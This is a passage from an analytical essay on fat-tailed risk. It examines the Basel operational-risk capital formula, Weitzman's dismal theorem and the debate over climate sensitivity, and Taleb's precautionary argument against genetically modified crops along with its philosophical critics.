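If this bank then suffers a single loss of €5 billion on top of its usual ones, its average annual loss over ten years rises by €500 million and L rises by €7.5 billion. The factor rises to 1.32, and the required capital to about €7.1 billion. A model that estimated the tail from the same record might have raised the requirement to several times its previous level.

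### Objections to the formula

Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2016), in *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*, criticised the version proposed that year. They simulated a thousand years of losses for banks whose size and true risk never changed. A large bank's required capital could more than double from one year to the next by chance alone. Two banks with the same risk could also face requirements that differed by a factor of more than two.

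This is a fair objection to a formula that was supposed to be stable. It is a weaker argument for returning to internal models, because a bank that refitted its model after each of those simulated years would also have seen its capital jump. The final formula reacts less to large losses than the proposed one. L has to grow almost ninefold for the factor to double from 1 to 2.

Peters and colleagues have other objections that are harder to dismiss. The formula treats earthquakes, cyberattacks and typing errors as if one process produced them all. It relies only on past data, so a bank that finds a new danger through scenario analysis need not hold more capital, and one that improves its controls has to wait years for a reduction. It also gives banks a reason to report fewer losses, or to record them under another type of risk. Peters and colleagues would keep internal models but standardise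 how banks build them. Two of them, Shevchenko and Peters, calculated that a direct estimate would take a million losses, so they do not think loss records are enough on their own and want models that combine several kinds of evidence.

Before the proposal came out, *Adios AMA* reported a more general worry among banks that they would invest less in understanding operational risk without internal models. That has happened only in part. According to *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA*, banks planned to use their models for the extra capital that supervisors can demand on top of the minimum. *Standardized Measurement Approach (SMA) vs Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)*, published in 2025, reaches the same conclusions as Peters and colleagues, but its summary follows theirs so closely that it adds little independent support.

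Critics on the other side think losses should count for more in the formula. The committee allows national regulators to set the factor to 1 for every bank, so that capital depends on size alone. The Institute of Operational Risk, a professional body, objected that this turns the requirement into a tax that grows with the size of the bank.

The European Union and the United Kingdom have chosen that option. The EU has applied the formula since January 2025, and in late 2026 British banks were preparing to apply it from January 2027. American regulators proposed their own version in 2023 and agreed to revise it after fierce opposition from banks. The American rule had not taken effect by late 2026, so the largest American banks were still calculating a 99.9% loss with internal models. Grant Thornton's *The Tower of Basel III*, which compares the three sets of rules, calls the result fragmented.

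### Precautions that depend less on the tail

The simple formula still depends on a tail estimate. Peters and colleagues explain that the 2016 proposal grew out of an earlier one, for which the committee's staff fitted curves to the losses of many banks, estimated a 99.9% loss for each and looked for a formula that reproduced the results. The committee therefore did the extrapolation once, instead of every bank doing its own. The committee could still be wrong about the tail, and then all banks would be wrong together. But a regulator has more data than any one bank and less reason to prefer a low estimate.

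Ames and colleagues suggested a compromise in which each bank estimates a less extreme quantile, such as 95%, and regulators multiply it by a fixed number. Going from the 90% to the 95% quantile multiplies a loss by 1.4 if the exponent is 2 and by 2 if it is 1, so a bank that gets the exponent wrong makes only a small error. Going from 95% to 99.9% requires a multiplier of 7 if the exponent is 2 and 50 if it is 1. Regulators would have to choose between these with hardly more evidence than before, but they would do so openly, and a bank's lucky record would no longer affect the choice.

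Extra capital helps whatever the tail looks like, but it helps much less when the tail is fat. Doubling a bank's capital would almost eliminate a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure if losses were normally distributed, but would only halve it if they followed a power law with exponent 1. Assuming normal losses can therefore greatly overstate how much protection a buffer gives.

Capital floors limit the damage from a model that underestimates risk. Under the current Basel rules, a bank that uses internal models for its loans and other risks will eventually need at least 72.5% of the capital the standard formulas would require. GlobalCapital's *Basel isn’t trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone* argues that a high floor could cripple the use of models and that local supervisors, who can already reject a bad one, are better placed to judge. Supervisors can reject a badly built model, but they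 don't have a thousand years of records either. A floor doesn't depend on anyone judging the model, so it seems worth having even if it makes good models less rewarding.

The leverage ratio doesn't depend on any estimate of the tail. It requires capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposures, however safe they seem. A government bond therefore needs as much capital as a risky loan of the same size, which encourages banks to choose the loan, so regulators use the ratio alongside the risk-based rules.

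Embrechts and colleagues write that no capital requirement would have saved Barings, and that the only way to control such losses is to control their causes. The bank's trader in Singapore was in charge of both trading and the office that recorded the trades, which let him hide his losses for more than two years. Putting someone else in charge of that office would have cost the bank very little, and it could have justified the change without knowing the tail exponent of trading fraud.

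## Climate change: when uncertainty about the odds dominates the decision

Banks can extrapolate from at least a few large losses, but climate analysts have no comparable record of what happens when people double the carbon dioxide in the air within a few centuries. Their estimates of the worst outcomes therefore depend heavily on how they treat their own uncertainty. In the late 2000s the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that this uncertainty could matter more for climate policy than the better-understood parts of the problem. Other economists disputed his mathematics, his data and his conclusions.

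### How doubt about the spread thickens a tail

Suppose a quantity follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Now suppose someone is unsure of the standard deviation and thinks it equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2. The average standard deviation is still 1, but extreme values become much more likely.

| Value exceeded | Standard deviation known to be 1 | Either 0.8 or 1.2 | Ratio |
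|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.4% | 0.97 |
| 3.09 (the 99.9% quantile) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 395 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 4,700 | 7 |
| 6 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 7 million | 145 |

Errors in either direction in estimating the standard deviation don't cancel out. A value above 6 is 290 times as likely with a standard deviation of 1.2 as with 1. With 0.8, the chance is practically zero, but it was already tiny with 1, so this barely lowers the average. If 0.8 and 1.2 are equally likely, the average chance is 145 times the chance with 1.

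Taleb and Cirillo (2019) repeat this step in *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails*. An estimated standard deviation has an error, the size of that error is also an estimate with its own error, and so on. In their simplest version, each level multiplies the standard deviation by either 1 + ε or 1 − ε, with equal probability, where ε is the error rate, so n levels give 2^n possible paths.

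With an error rate of 10%, five levels of error make a value above 5 about 146 times as likely as under the original normal distribution, and 25 levels make it about 5,300 times as likely. With an error rate of 1%, five levels raise the chance by only 16%, and 25 levels nearly double it. (The paper swaps the captions for these two sets of results, so its text wrongly links the largest increases to the 1% rate.) The effect is limited if the errors shrink from level to level. If the first error is 20% and each later one is nine-tenths of the one before, the variance never rises by more than 23%, although the tails stay fatter than those of a normal distribution.

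None of this yet gives a power law. After n levels the standard deviation is at most (1 + ε)^n times the original, so far enough out the tail falls as fast as that of a normal distribution with that standard deviation. Taleb and Cirillo also consider many small, independent errors in the precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. Its logarithm is then roughly normal, and the tail is still thinner than any power law.

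They get a power law by replacing that distribution of the precision with a gamma distribution, which has a similar shape and makes the mathematics easier. The result is a Student's t-distribution. Extreme outcomes come from very low precision, which the gamma distribution makes more probable. They describe the replacement as a lower bound on the risk because the gamma distribution has a thinner upper tail, but that tail covers high precision. To get a power law, one has to assume that very large spreads are not too improbable.

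### Estimates of climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in the Earth's average surface temperature if carbon dioxide doubles and stays doubled. Without feedbacks it would be about 1.2 °C. But warming changes clouds, ice and water vapour in ways that cause more warming. If feedbacks supply a share g of the final warming, the sensitivity is

S = 1.2 / (1 − g)

A share of 0.6 gives a sensitivity of 3 °C. If the true share is 0.2 lower, the sensitivity is 2 °C, but if it is 0.2 higher, the sensitivity is 6 °C. Even symmetrical uncertainty about feedbacks therefore gives a long upper tail for warming.

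In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, put the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 2 to 4.5 °C and said that it could not exclude much higher values. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2008) took 22 studies the panel had cited and found the level of warming that had a 5% chance of being exceeded in each. The average was 7 °C. He also put the chance of more than 10 °C at about 1%. An earlier draft, *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life* (Weitzman, 2007), used 18 studies and got an average of 6.2 °C.

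These figures left out carbon that warming might release from thawing permafrost and other soils. Weitzman used an estimate that such releases add 0.067 to g, which raises 7 °C to 11.5 °C and 10 °C to 22.6 °C. He rounded the results to a 5% chance of more than 10 °C and a 1% chance of more than 20 °C, and called them "wildly-uncertain unbelievably-crude ballpark estimates".

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), the Yale economist William Nordhaus objected to the averaging. He considered two estimates of the same mean, one from 10 observations and the other from 10,000. Averaging their upper limits gives a margin of error more than 15 times too wide, because the small sample should hardly affect the result. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman answered that the 22 studies used different models and methods, so they were not samples from one correct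 model. He added that he would still find the numbers disturbing if the true chance were 2% instead of 5%.

Some of the tail may also come from the prior, the probabilities analysts assumed before they looked at any data. *Can we believe in high climate sensitivity?* questions estimates that give more than a 5% chance of exceeding 6 °C and stresses that every such estimate needs a prior. A prior that treats all values from 0 to 20 °C as equally likely starts with a 70% chance of more than 6 °C, though it may look neutral.

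### The dismal theorem

Weitzman's main argument doesn't depend on these numbers. He compares consumption today, set at 1, with consumption about two centuries from now, after subtracting all climate damage. Let y be the natural logarithm of future consumption, so that y = −2.3 means people consume a tenth as much as today. Suppose y is normally distributed with a known mean μ and an unknown standard deviation s.

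People can learn about s only from limited evidence, which Weitzman treats as n observations of y. He starts from a prior proportional to s^(−k), where a larger k means more initial confidence that the spread is small. Bayes' rule then gives a weight to each possible s. Averaging the normal curves with these weights gives the distribution a person should use for prediction, which is a Student's t with a density proportional to

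[1 + (y − μ)² / (n × v)]^(−(n + k)/2)

where v is the average squared distance of the observations from μ. The tail exponent is n + k − 1. More evidence makes the tail thinner but never turns it back into a normal one. This is the gamma assumption in another form, because under this prior the precision has a gamma distribution after the observations.

The next ingredient is a standard formula for how much people value consumption:

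U(C) = C^(1 − η) / (1 − η)

η measures aversion to risk, and Weitzman considers 2 a plausible value. At η = 2, utility is −1/C, so each further halving of consumption lowers utility by twice as much as the one before. The value of one extra unit of consumption is C^(−η), which equals e^(−ηy).

The value today of one guaranteed unit of future consumption is e^(−ηy) times the probability density of y, added up over all values of y. The factor e^(−ηy) grows exponentially as y falls. If s is known, the tail of the normal distribution shrinks fast enough to keep the total finite, but the tail of the t-distribution shrinks only as a power of |y|, so the total is infinite. The expected loss of utility is infinite too. Discounting the future doesn't help, because infinity multiplied by any fixed discount factor is still infinite.

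The infinity comes from futures in which almost no consumption is left. With 20 observations, k = 1 and η = 2, the product starts to grow without limit only when consumption falls below roughly 1/36,000 of today's level, and everyone would have starved long before that. Weitzman therefore adds a floor, a level of consumption below which civilisation would not survive. He ties it to λ, which measures how much extra consumption society would demand in return for accepting a small risk of its own end. If λ is 100, society would accept an extra risk of 1 in 10,000 only in return for about 1% more consumption. With η = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ) of today's level.

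The floor makes the total finite, but the total grows without limit as λ increases, however large n and k are. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

### The bound determines the answer

In one of Weitzman's examples, the chance of a catastrophe that ends civilisation is 0.5% and λ is 1,000. Society should then be willing to give up 83% of its consumption to remove the risk. With η = 2, the share for a catastrophe of probability q is qλ/(1 + qλ). The table applies this formula to other values of λ.

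| λ | Lowest survivable consumption, as a share of today's | Consumption worth giving up to remove a 0.5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 5% |
| 100 | 1% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% |

Weitzman takes about 100 as a rough figure for the value people place on their own lives. He presumes the figure for civilisation is much higher, and hopes at best to be accurate within a factor of ten. Going from 10 to 1,000, a factor of ten either side of 100, changes the answer from 5% of consumption to 83%.

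The formula that converts warming into economic damage is another weak point. Most economic models of the climate at the time multiplied consumption by 1/(1 + γT²), where T is the warming and γ is chosen to fit modest damage at 2 or 3 °C. Weitzman preferred e^(−γT²), which is almost the same at low temperatures. If both formulas give a 3% loss at 3 °C, the first gives a loss of 26% at 10 °C and 58% at 20 °C, while the second gives 29% and 74%. Weitzman thought that warming of 10 to 20 °C would effectively destroy the planet as we know it, so he considered even the higher figures far too low. No data can settle which formula is right, since nobody has seen an economy at such temperatures.

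### Replies to the theorem

Nordhaus pointed out that Weitzman's utility function, without a floor, absurdly implies that society should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of a strike were one in 10^1,000,000. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, likewise argues that it makes little sense to give an extra unit of consumption unlimited value. If that value has an upper limit, its average is finite even under a fat tail.

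Pindyck adds that a thin tail can then justify more spending on emission cuts than a fat one. In the first table in this section, for example, doubt about the standard deviation lowered the chance of exceeding 1 from 15.9% to 15.4%. If all values above 1 were equally bad, that doubt would slightly reduce the expected loss.

*Uncertain Outcomes and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2009) fitted gamma distributions to published estimates of warming and its economic effects. It found that society should generally be willing to give up less than 2% of consumption to limit warming. That result is a useful check on Weitzman's numbers, but gamma distributions have thin tails, so this choice excluded most of the risk that worried Weitzman.

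Nordhaus also looked for fat tails in economic history. In data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, output per person fell by at least 15% in 11% of the overlapping ten-year periods and by more than half in about 1% of them. If the lower tail of consumption follows a power law, the average value of an extra unit of consumption is finite as long as the tail exponent is greater than η. His estimates of the exponent ranged from 2.3 to 4.5, and he concluded that the tail was not fat enough for the theorem to apply.

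This evidence is weaker than it looks. The estimate for the worst collapses was 2.36 ± 0.75, so it does not clearly exceed 2. Most of the worst declines came from wars and swings in commodity prices, in countries that could still trade with others or receive aid. Warming of 10 °C would affect every country, so no help could come from outside.

Nordhaus also argues that climate sensitivity has an upper limit. Antarctic ice records show carbon dioxide and temperature rising and falling together over 400,000 years. A simple comparison of the two gives a sensitivity of about 11 °C, which should be an overestimate because warming also releases carbon dioxide. Nordhaus would therefore cut off the distribution at around 12 °C. Weitzman had already replied to this kind of argument that damage could be unlimited even if temperature is not. A cut-off at 12 °C removes the infinity only if people could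 survive that much warming.

Critics also complained that the theorem would apply to too many dangers. In a passage that Weitzman quotes, Nordhaus wrote that anyone who accepted it would "probably dissolve in a sea of anxiety". Arguments that treat ruin from genetically modified crops as an infinite harm face the same objection. Weitzman listed about half a dozen serious candidates besides climate change, including pandemics and strangelets, and agreed that each might deserve its own analysis.

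He thought climate change was worse than most other potential catastrophes because people know so little about its extremes. Astronomers can use orbits and past impacts to estimate the chance of a large asteroid strike, which is thousands of times lower than his 1% estimate for extreme warming. By contrast, carbon dioxide had stayed between about 180 and 280 parts per million for 800,000 years but reached 385 by 2009. It had never before risen by as much as 25 parts per million within a thousand years, and it had just done so in ten years.

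The most important objection for policy seems to be that the theorem doesn't compare policies. If no measure could stop the worst asteroids, Nordhaus notes, their enormous expected damage would be irrelevant to the choice between measures. A policy's value depends on how much it lowers the risk. In Weitzman's example, a policy that cut the chance of catastrophe from 0.5% to 0.4% would be worth about 9% of consumption if λ is 100 and 50% if it is 1,000. Without an estimate of the reduction in risk, the theorem cannot justify any particular amount of spending.

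In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, the economist Antony Millner groups criticisms of the theorem by whether they dispute its relevance to cost-benefit analysis, the fat tail or the utility function. He finds the first two groups formally valid.

Weitzman conceded that real willingness to pay cannot be infinite. He took the infinity as a warning that the result depends on assumptions nobody can check. Imposing a cut-off makes the result finite, but its size then depends on where the analyst puts the cut-off. He also pointed out that Nordhaus used the same kind of utility function in his climate models.

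Nordhaus has a useful test for how serious this dependence is. Planners deciding how far from a fault to allow buildings might first consider only earthquakes that happen at least once a century, then add those that happen once in 1,000 years, then once in 10,000. If the safe distance soon stops growing, they can ignore the rest of the tail. If it keeps growing, they have no best answer. An economist can do the same with climate damage and report whether the recommended policy stops changing.

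### A thicker tail without an infinity

A later paper, *A Precautionary Tale of Uncertain Tail Fattening* (Weitzman, 2012), makes an argument that needs no utility function. It examines how quickly probability falls as warming increases, and what follows if experts disagree about that rate.

Suppose two experts agree about the chance of exceeding 4.5 °C. One thinks the probability falls to a fifth with each further degree, and the other thinks it takes four degrees to fall that far. At 8.5 °C, the first expert's probability is 1/625 of its starting value and the second's is 1/5. Someone who trusts them equally should use the average, about 1/10 of the starting value, and nearly all of that comes from the second expert. The more pessimistic expert's share of the average keeps growing at higher temperatures.

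Weitzman used interviews in which 14 leading climate scientists each estimated the climate sensitivities that had a 25% and a 5% chance of being exceeded. The gap between the two estimates, over which the probability falls to a fifth, ranged from 0.6 to 4 °C and averaged 1.8 °C. He assumed that each expert's tail was exponential beyond 4.5 °C and that the rates of decline followed a gamma distribution. The table compares the resulting tail with one that has a single average rate. All the probabilities are conditional on a sensitivity of at least 4.5 °C.

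| Sensitivity of at least | One average rate | Uncertain rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 58% | 59% |
| 7 °C | 6.5% | 11% |
| 10 °C | 0.25% | 1.7% |
| 12 °C | 0.03% | 0.66% |

Uncertainty about the rate barely changes the probability of reaching at least 5 °C, but it raises the probability of at least 10 °C sevenfold and of at least 12 °C more than twentyfold. If the chance of exceeding 4.5 °C is 17%, as Weitzman interpreted the IPCC, this uncertainty raises the overall chance of at least 10 °C from about 1 in 2,400 to 1 in 340.

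Weitzman called the example crude, and 14 opinions are weak evidence. The gamma curve again makes the tail a power law by allowing rates of decline close to zero. If even the most pessimistic expert's tail fell at some minimum rate, the combined tail would eventually fall at that rate too. But the argument from disagreement would still hold over the range that matters here, and it avoids most of the objections to the dismal theorem.

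### How the evidence on high sensitivity has changed

In its fifth report, in 2013, the IPCC gave a likely range for climate sensitivity of 1.5 to 4.5 °C and no best estimate. It considered values above 6 °C very unlikely, which it defines as a chance of at most 10%. In its sixth report, in 2021, the panel narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4 °C, with a best estimate of 3 °C and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. It combined evidence from physical processes, recent warming and the distant past, much as Nordhaus had recommended.

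The value with a 5% chance of being exceeded is therefore now about 5 °C, compared with Weitzman's 7 °C. His calculation for thawing soils adds 0.067 to the feedbacks, which raises the new value to 6.9 °C, far below the 11.5 °C he obtained.

Researchers still dispute the upper end of climate sensitivity. Some climate models prepared for the 2021 report had sensitivities above 5 °C, which other evidence did not support. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026) weights models by how well they fit the data. James Hansen and colleagues argued in 2023 for a sensitivity of about 4.8 °C, while Vincent Cooper and colleagues concluded in 2024 that evidence from the last ice age supports about 2.9 °C.

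According to *Beliefs, evidence, and climate action* (Freeman, Groom and colleagues, June 2026), a narrower range with a lower upper end gives a policymaker who takes each report at face value less reason to act. But policymakers already have beliefs, and one who wants those beliefs to be accurate should combine them with the evidence. Someone whom the 2013 report failed to convince may then have more reason to invest in clean energy after the 2021 report.

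A simplified example with normal distributions illustrates why. Suppose a sceptical minister thinks the sensitivity is about 2 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.75. The first report estimates 3 °C with a standard deviation of 1.5, which is so imprecise that the minister's estimate rises only to 2.2 °C. If a later report estimates 3 °C with a standard deviation of 0.75, it deserves as much weight as the minister's own view, and the combined estimate is 2.5 °C. The minister's probability that the sensitivity exceeds 3 °C is then 17%, compared with 12% using the first report.

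By contrast, the minister's chance of more than 4 °C of warming falls from 0.37% with the first report to 0.23% with the later one. Whether she should spend more therefore depends on how much of the expected damage comes from moderate warming and how much from extreme warming.

### Emission cuts as insurance

People insure their houses against fire, although they expect to pay the insurer more than they get back, because the money would arrive when they needed it most. Weitzman thought economists should similarly treat emission cuts as protection against an unlikely disaster. Emission cuts are more like fireproofing than insurance, however, since they lower the chance of a disaster and don't pay anyone afterwards.

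This way of thinking also helps when experts disagree. If one adviser says a house needs fire insurance and an equally credible one says it doesn't, the owner should buy it, because being wrongly uninsured costs far more than an unnecessary policy. Similarly, someone who gives each of the two tails in the last table a 50% chance of being right should put the chance of at least 10 °C at about 1%, four times the thin-tailed figure and more than half the fat-tailed one.

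Waiting for better evidence would be less risky if people could undo the warming later. Weitzman cites rough estimates that 35% of the carbon dioxide people add to the air remains after 100 years, 20% after 1,000 and 10% after 10,000. Large-scale removal was not a realistic option when he wrote. Spending on clean energy is also hard to recover, but the loss would be mostly financial.

The insurance argument has to allow for time, though. Very high warming would take centuries to develop fully because the oceans must first absorb enormous amounts of heat. At a discount rate of 1% a year, damage in 500 years counts about 1/145 as much as the same damage today. Stand Up Economist's *climate change fat tails my paper with gerard roe* notes that whether the fat tail should dominate policy depends on assumptions about factors such as future economic growth. The delay also gives people time to learn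 and adapt, if they notice the danger before most of the warming is unavoidable.

The argument doesn't determine how much to spend on protection either. For comparison, Weitzman estimated that Americans already spent about 3% of national income on keeping the environment clean.

Remedies have tail risks of their own. Weitzman saw spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere as a possible emergency measure because it looks cheap and could cool the planet quickly, but he warned of unknown and possibly nasty side effects. He wanted much more research on it but did not want it to be the first line of defence. The particles fall out within a year or two, whereas much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries. If a war or a political collapse stopped the spraying, the warming it had offset would return within a few years.

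The shift away from fossil fuels could also go badly wrong. *Transition risks are also fat-tailed* (Mercure and Baricuatro, 2026) argues that analysts miss much of this danger because they usually model it as a sudden rise in the price of carbon. As electric cars and renewable energy reduce demand, governments that depend on oil and gas may fight to keep their share of a shrinking market. Mercure and Baricuatro expect booms, busts and armed conflict, leading to inflation and bad loans.

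Some of these dangers would exist without any new climate policy, because cheap Chinese electric cars are already cutting demand for oil. Steady emission cuts still seem a better first choice than spraying particles, because governments can slow the cuts if they cause trouble but could not safely stop spraying once the world relied on it.

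## Modified crops and mirror bacteria: when precaution should override cost and benefit

Weitzman derived an infinite loss from a formula for the value of consumption and took it as a warning about his assumptions. In 2014, Taleb and four co-authors reached an infinite loss with a shorter argument and took it literally. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, they argued that nobody should weigh costs against benefits when an action could ruin the whole planet. They put genetically modified crops in this class but thought that nuclear power mostly falls outside it.

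Taleb's co-authors were Rupert Read, Raphael Douady, Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam. When they wrote, modified varieties made up almost 90% of the maize and 94% of the soya grown in the United States. Ten years later, a group of biologists called for precaution against mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made, and their case was much stronger than the one Taleb and his co-authors had made against modified crops.

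### The ruin argument

Taleb and his co-authors measure harm by how much an event destroys and how long the damage lasts. Because ruin is permanent, they treat its harm as infinite, so any chance of it, however small, outweighs every finite benefit. If small risks of ruin are repeated often enough, ruin also becomes nearly certain. They therefore demand near-certain safety from any action whose harm could spread through a whole connected system.

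They think modified crops meet this description because plants reproduce and cross with wild relatives, so nobody can recall them. Farmers also grow the same few varieties over huge areas, and nearly everyone eats the products. They argue that in traditional breeding, a harmful variation dies out locally before it can spread. With genetic modification, a company can put a new gene into most of a country's maize within a few years.

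A reactor accident can be terrible, but its effects are mostly local and experts have studied them at length. The authors therefore accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for nuclear power as long as its scale stays limited. (Taleb disclosed that an association of nuclear operators had paid him for lecturing in 2011.)

"The Precautionary Principle" also answers many objections. Some critics say that nothing is totally safe and that people take risks whenever they cross a road. The paper replies that one pedestrian's death does not spread to everyone else. Others point out that potatoes and tomatoes came to Europe from the Americas without an environmental disaster. The paper responds that farmers had developed those plants slowly, and that surviving one round of Russian roulette does not make the next one safe. To those who hope modified crops will reduce hunger, it replies that hunger is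 mainly the result of bad policy, and notes that Americans were turning more than 40% of their maize into fuel.

Some people who use probability theory to argue against modified crops, when asked whether they are biologists, answer that nobody asks an expert on roulette odds whether he is a carpenter. This reply is weak because probability theory gives the odds for a fair wheel, but a carpenter may be the person to ask whether the wheel is level. Whether a modified maize plant could wreck ecosystems around the world is a question about plants, and the mathematics of ruin matters only if the answer might be yes.

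### Does repeated risk make ruin certain?

A constant risk makes ruin certain in the end, but a shrinking one may not. Suppose the exposures are independent and carry risks p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, all below 1. The chance of surviving every one of them is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

The chance of surviving every exposure stays above zero if the sum of all the risks is finite, and falls to zero if the sum is infinite. If the nth exposure carries a risk of 1/(10,000 × n²), the total risk over an endless series is only about 1 in 6,000. If it carries a risk of 1/(10,000 × n), the sum is infinite and ruin is eventually certain. But the chance of ruin would reach 50% only after about 10^3010 exposures, more than could occur in the lifetime of any planet.

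It is also unclear what counts as an exposure to modified crops. Each new variety may be a separate risk. Or the danger may lie in something all modified crops share, in which case humanity took most of the risk when farmers first planted them widely in the 1990s.

The clean record doesn't help much in either case. If farmers have planted 500 modified varieties without ruin, the rule of three excludes only a risk above 0.6% per variety, which would be far too high a risk to take with the planet. Even that bound is doubtful because of survivorship bias. The argument that a case for safety needs better evidence than past survival is correct.

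Survivorship bias also weakens their own claim about nature. They treat the risk of ruin from natural variation as practically zero because the Earth has survived trillions of variations and "otherwise we would not be here". Tegmark and Bostrom found the same flaw in the argument that particle colliders are safe.

### Infinite costs on both sides

Suppose a government must either allow modified crops or ban them, and each choice carries some chance of ruin. Planting them might release a harmful gene. Banning them might make a future famine worse, and the famine might lead to a nuclear war. If ruin has an infinite cost, any positive chance of it has an infinite expected cost. The two options then have the same expected cost, even if the probability of ruin is one in ten under one and one in 10^30 under the other.

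The government could instead choose whichever option has the lower probability of ruin, and consider ordinary benefits only to break a tie. This rule would give an answer, but it could let a tiny difference in risk override everything else. If a ban were riskier by one part in a trillion, the government would have to allow the crops, regardless of their other effects. It would also need to estimate which option is riskier, whereas Taleb and his co-authors say their method works "without computing probabilities".

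They would probably answer that a ban returns people to a way of farming that humanity has long survived, while planting modified crops adds something new. That is a sensible reason to think the ban is less risky, but it is still a judgement about probabilities, and evidence about the crops can change it.

Another solution is to treat very small probabilities as zero, as the authors do for natural variation. But that requires choosing a threshold, and the risk from modified crops might fall below it too. A third is to treat the loss as enormous but finite, which makes cost-benefit analysis usable again. This also seems more accurate, since the Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in roughly a billion years.

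### The evidence on modified crops

In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published *Genetically Engineered Crops*, a review of more than 900 studies. The committee found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops then on sale were more dangerous to human health than conventional ones. It compared disease trends in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten modified food since the 1990s, with those in Britain and western Europe, where they had eaten little. It found no differences in cancer, diabetes, kidney disease or allergies attributable to modified food.

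The committee found no conclusive evidence that the crops had caused environmental problems, though weeds that had evolved resistance to herbicides were a major problem for farmers. It acknowledged that subtle or slow effects are hard to detect.

Krimsky and Schwab (2017) reported in *Conflicts of interest among committee members in the National Academies' genetically engineered crop study* that six of the committee's 20 members had financial conflicts of interest that the review did not disclose. Others would object to the committee's reasoning. When the World Health Organization said it had found no ill effects from modified food, Taleb and his co-authors replied that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence.

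That reply is right about ruin but too sweeping about smaller harms. Suppose harms from modified crops follow a power law with a tail exponent of 1. There should then be about 1,000 events of at least some moderate size for every disaster a thousand times larger. Two decades with few such events would be evidence against a disaster. Feynman used similar reasoning when he said that a dangerous Shuttle would produce near-failures. This reasoning fails only if the danger would come without warning, which nobody can rule out completely.

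The contrast with traditional breeding is also weaker than the ruin argument requires. By 1970, conventional breeders had put one inherited trait, a form of male sterility that saved labour, into roughly 80% of American maize. A fungus that attacked plants with this trait then destroyed about 15% of the harvest. Traditional breeding had therefore made most of the country's maize vulnerable to the same disease. But the harvest recovered after seed companies went back to other varieties, so even a very widespread loss need not be ruin.

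Modified plants can escape. A herbicide-resistant grass spread from test plots in Oregon in the early 2000s and still grows wild there. But the ruin argument lacks a plausible way for such an escape to cause worldwide, permanent damage. A plant can spread without doing much harm, and maize barely survives without farmers.

### Sunstein's objection

Lawyers and philosophers have also asked whether any strong precautionary principle can guide a decision. For example, a government may have to decide whether farmers can plant maize modified to survive drought. It expects better harvests in dry years but cannot rule out serious ecological damage.

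The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) and *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong precaution forbids every option. Allowing the maize risks ecological damage and banning it risks hunger, so a rule against anything that might cause serious harm rules out both. He thought the principle seems to offer clear guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They fear new technology more than familiar hunger, for example, and tend to believe nature is benign.

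In April 2024, a Philippine appeals court revoked the permit to grow golden rice because of uncertainty about its safety. Scientists had modified this rice to supply vitamin A, a lack of which blinds and kills many children in poor countries. Taleb and his co-authors had argued that governments can add vitamins to food in other ways. If they do, the ban does little harm, but otherwise some children will probably die because of it.

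Sunstein still supported precaution against the most serious risks when nobody can assign probabilities. Under his anti-catastrophe principle, a government should then lean towards the option with the least bad worst case, but also consider what that option costs and what new risks it creates. For the drought-resistant maize, it would compare the worst ecological outcome with the worst famine. It would also ask whether a cheaper measure than a ban, such as keeping the maize away from wild relatives, would remove most of the danger.

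### Is precaution incoherent?

The philosopher Martin Peterson went further in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006). He stated the principle as a rule that, if the fatal outcomes of two acts are equally bad, one should prefer the act less likely to have a fatal outcome. He then proved that no ranking of acts can obey this rule together with several other conditions he considered reasonable.

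The most problematic condition is roughly that a large enough improvement in the chance of good outcomes can make up for some risk of a fatal one. Suppose the maize would prevent a famine but raise the probability of an ecological catastrophe from 1 in a billion to 1.001 in a billion. Peterson's version of precaution forbids the maize, however severe the famine. His other condition implies that a large enough benefit would justify so small an increase in risk, so a government cannot accept both.

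Thomas Boyer-Kassem replied in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017). He argued that Peterson's treatment of uncertainty is not general enough, which matters because people often invoke precaution when they can't say which act is more likely to be fatal. He also objected that people who consider a catastrophe and ordinary benefits impossible to compare have no reason to accept that enough benefit makes up for the risk. Finally, he thought Peterson's rule misrepresents the precautionary principle. The Rio Declaration, for instance, does not require governments to minimise the probability of catastrophe regardless of cost. Peterson defended his proof in the same journal.

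Boyer-Kassem seems right that the proof does not refute precaution in general. But it does show that anyone who considers ruin infinitely harmful must want the government to refuse the maize, whatever its benefits, if it adds even a one-in-a-trillion chance of ruin. Few people would want to live under a government that decided everything this way.

### When to prepare for the worst

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner tried to define when it is reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. He started from three conditions set out by the philosopher John Rawls: the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options have outcomes they cannot accept. Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic, which excludes invented dangers such as the pencilet described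 by Schneier's commenter.

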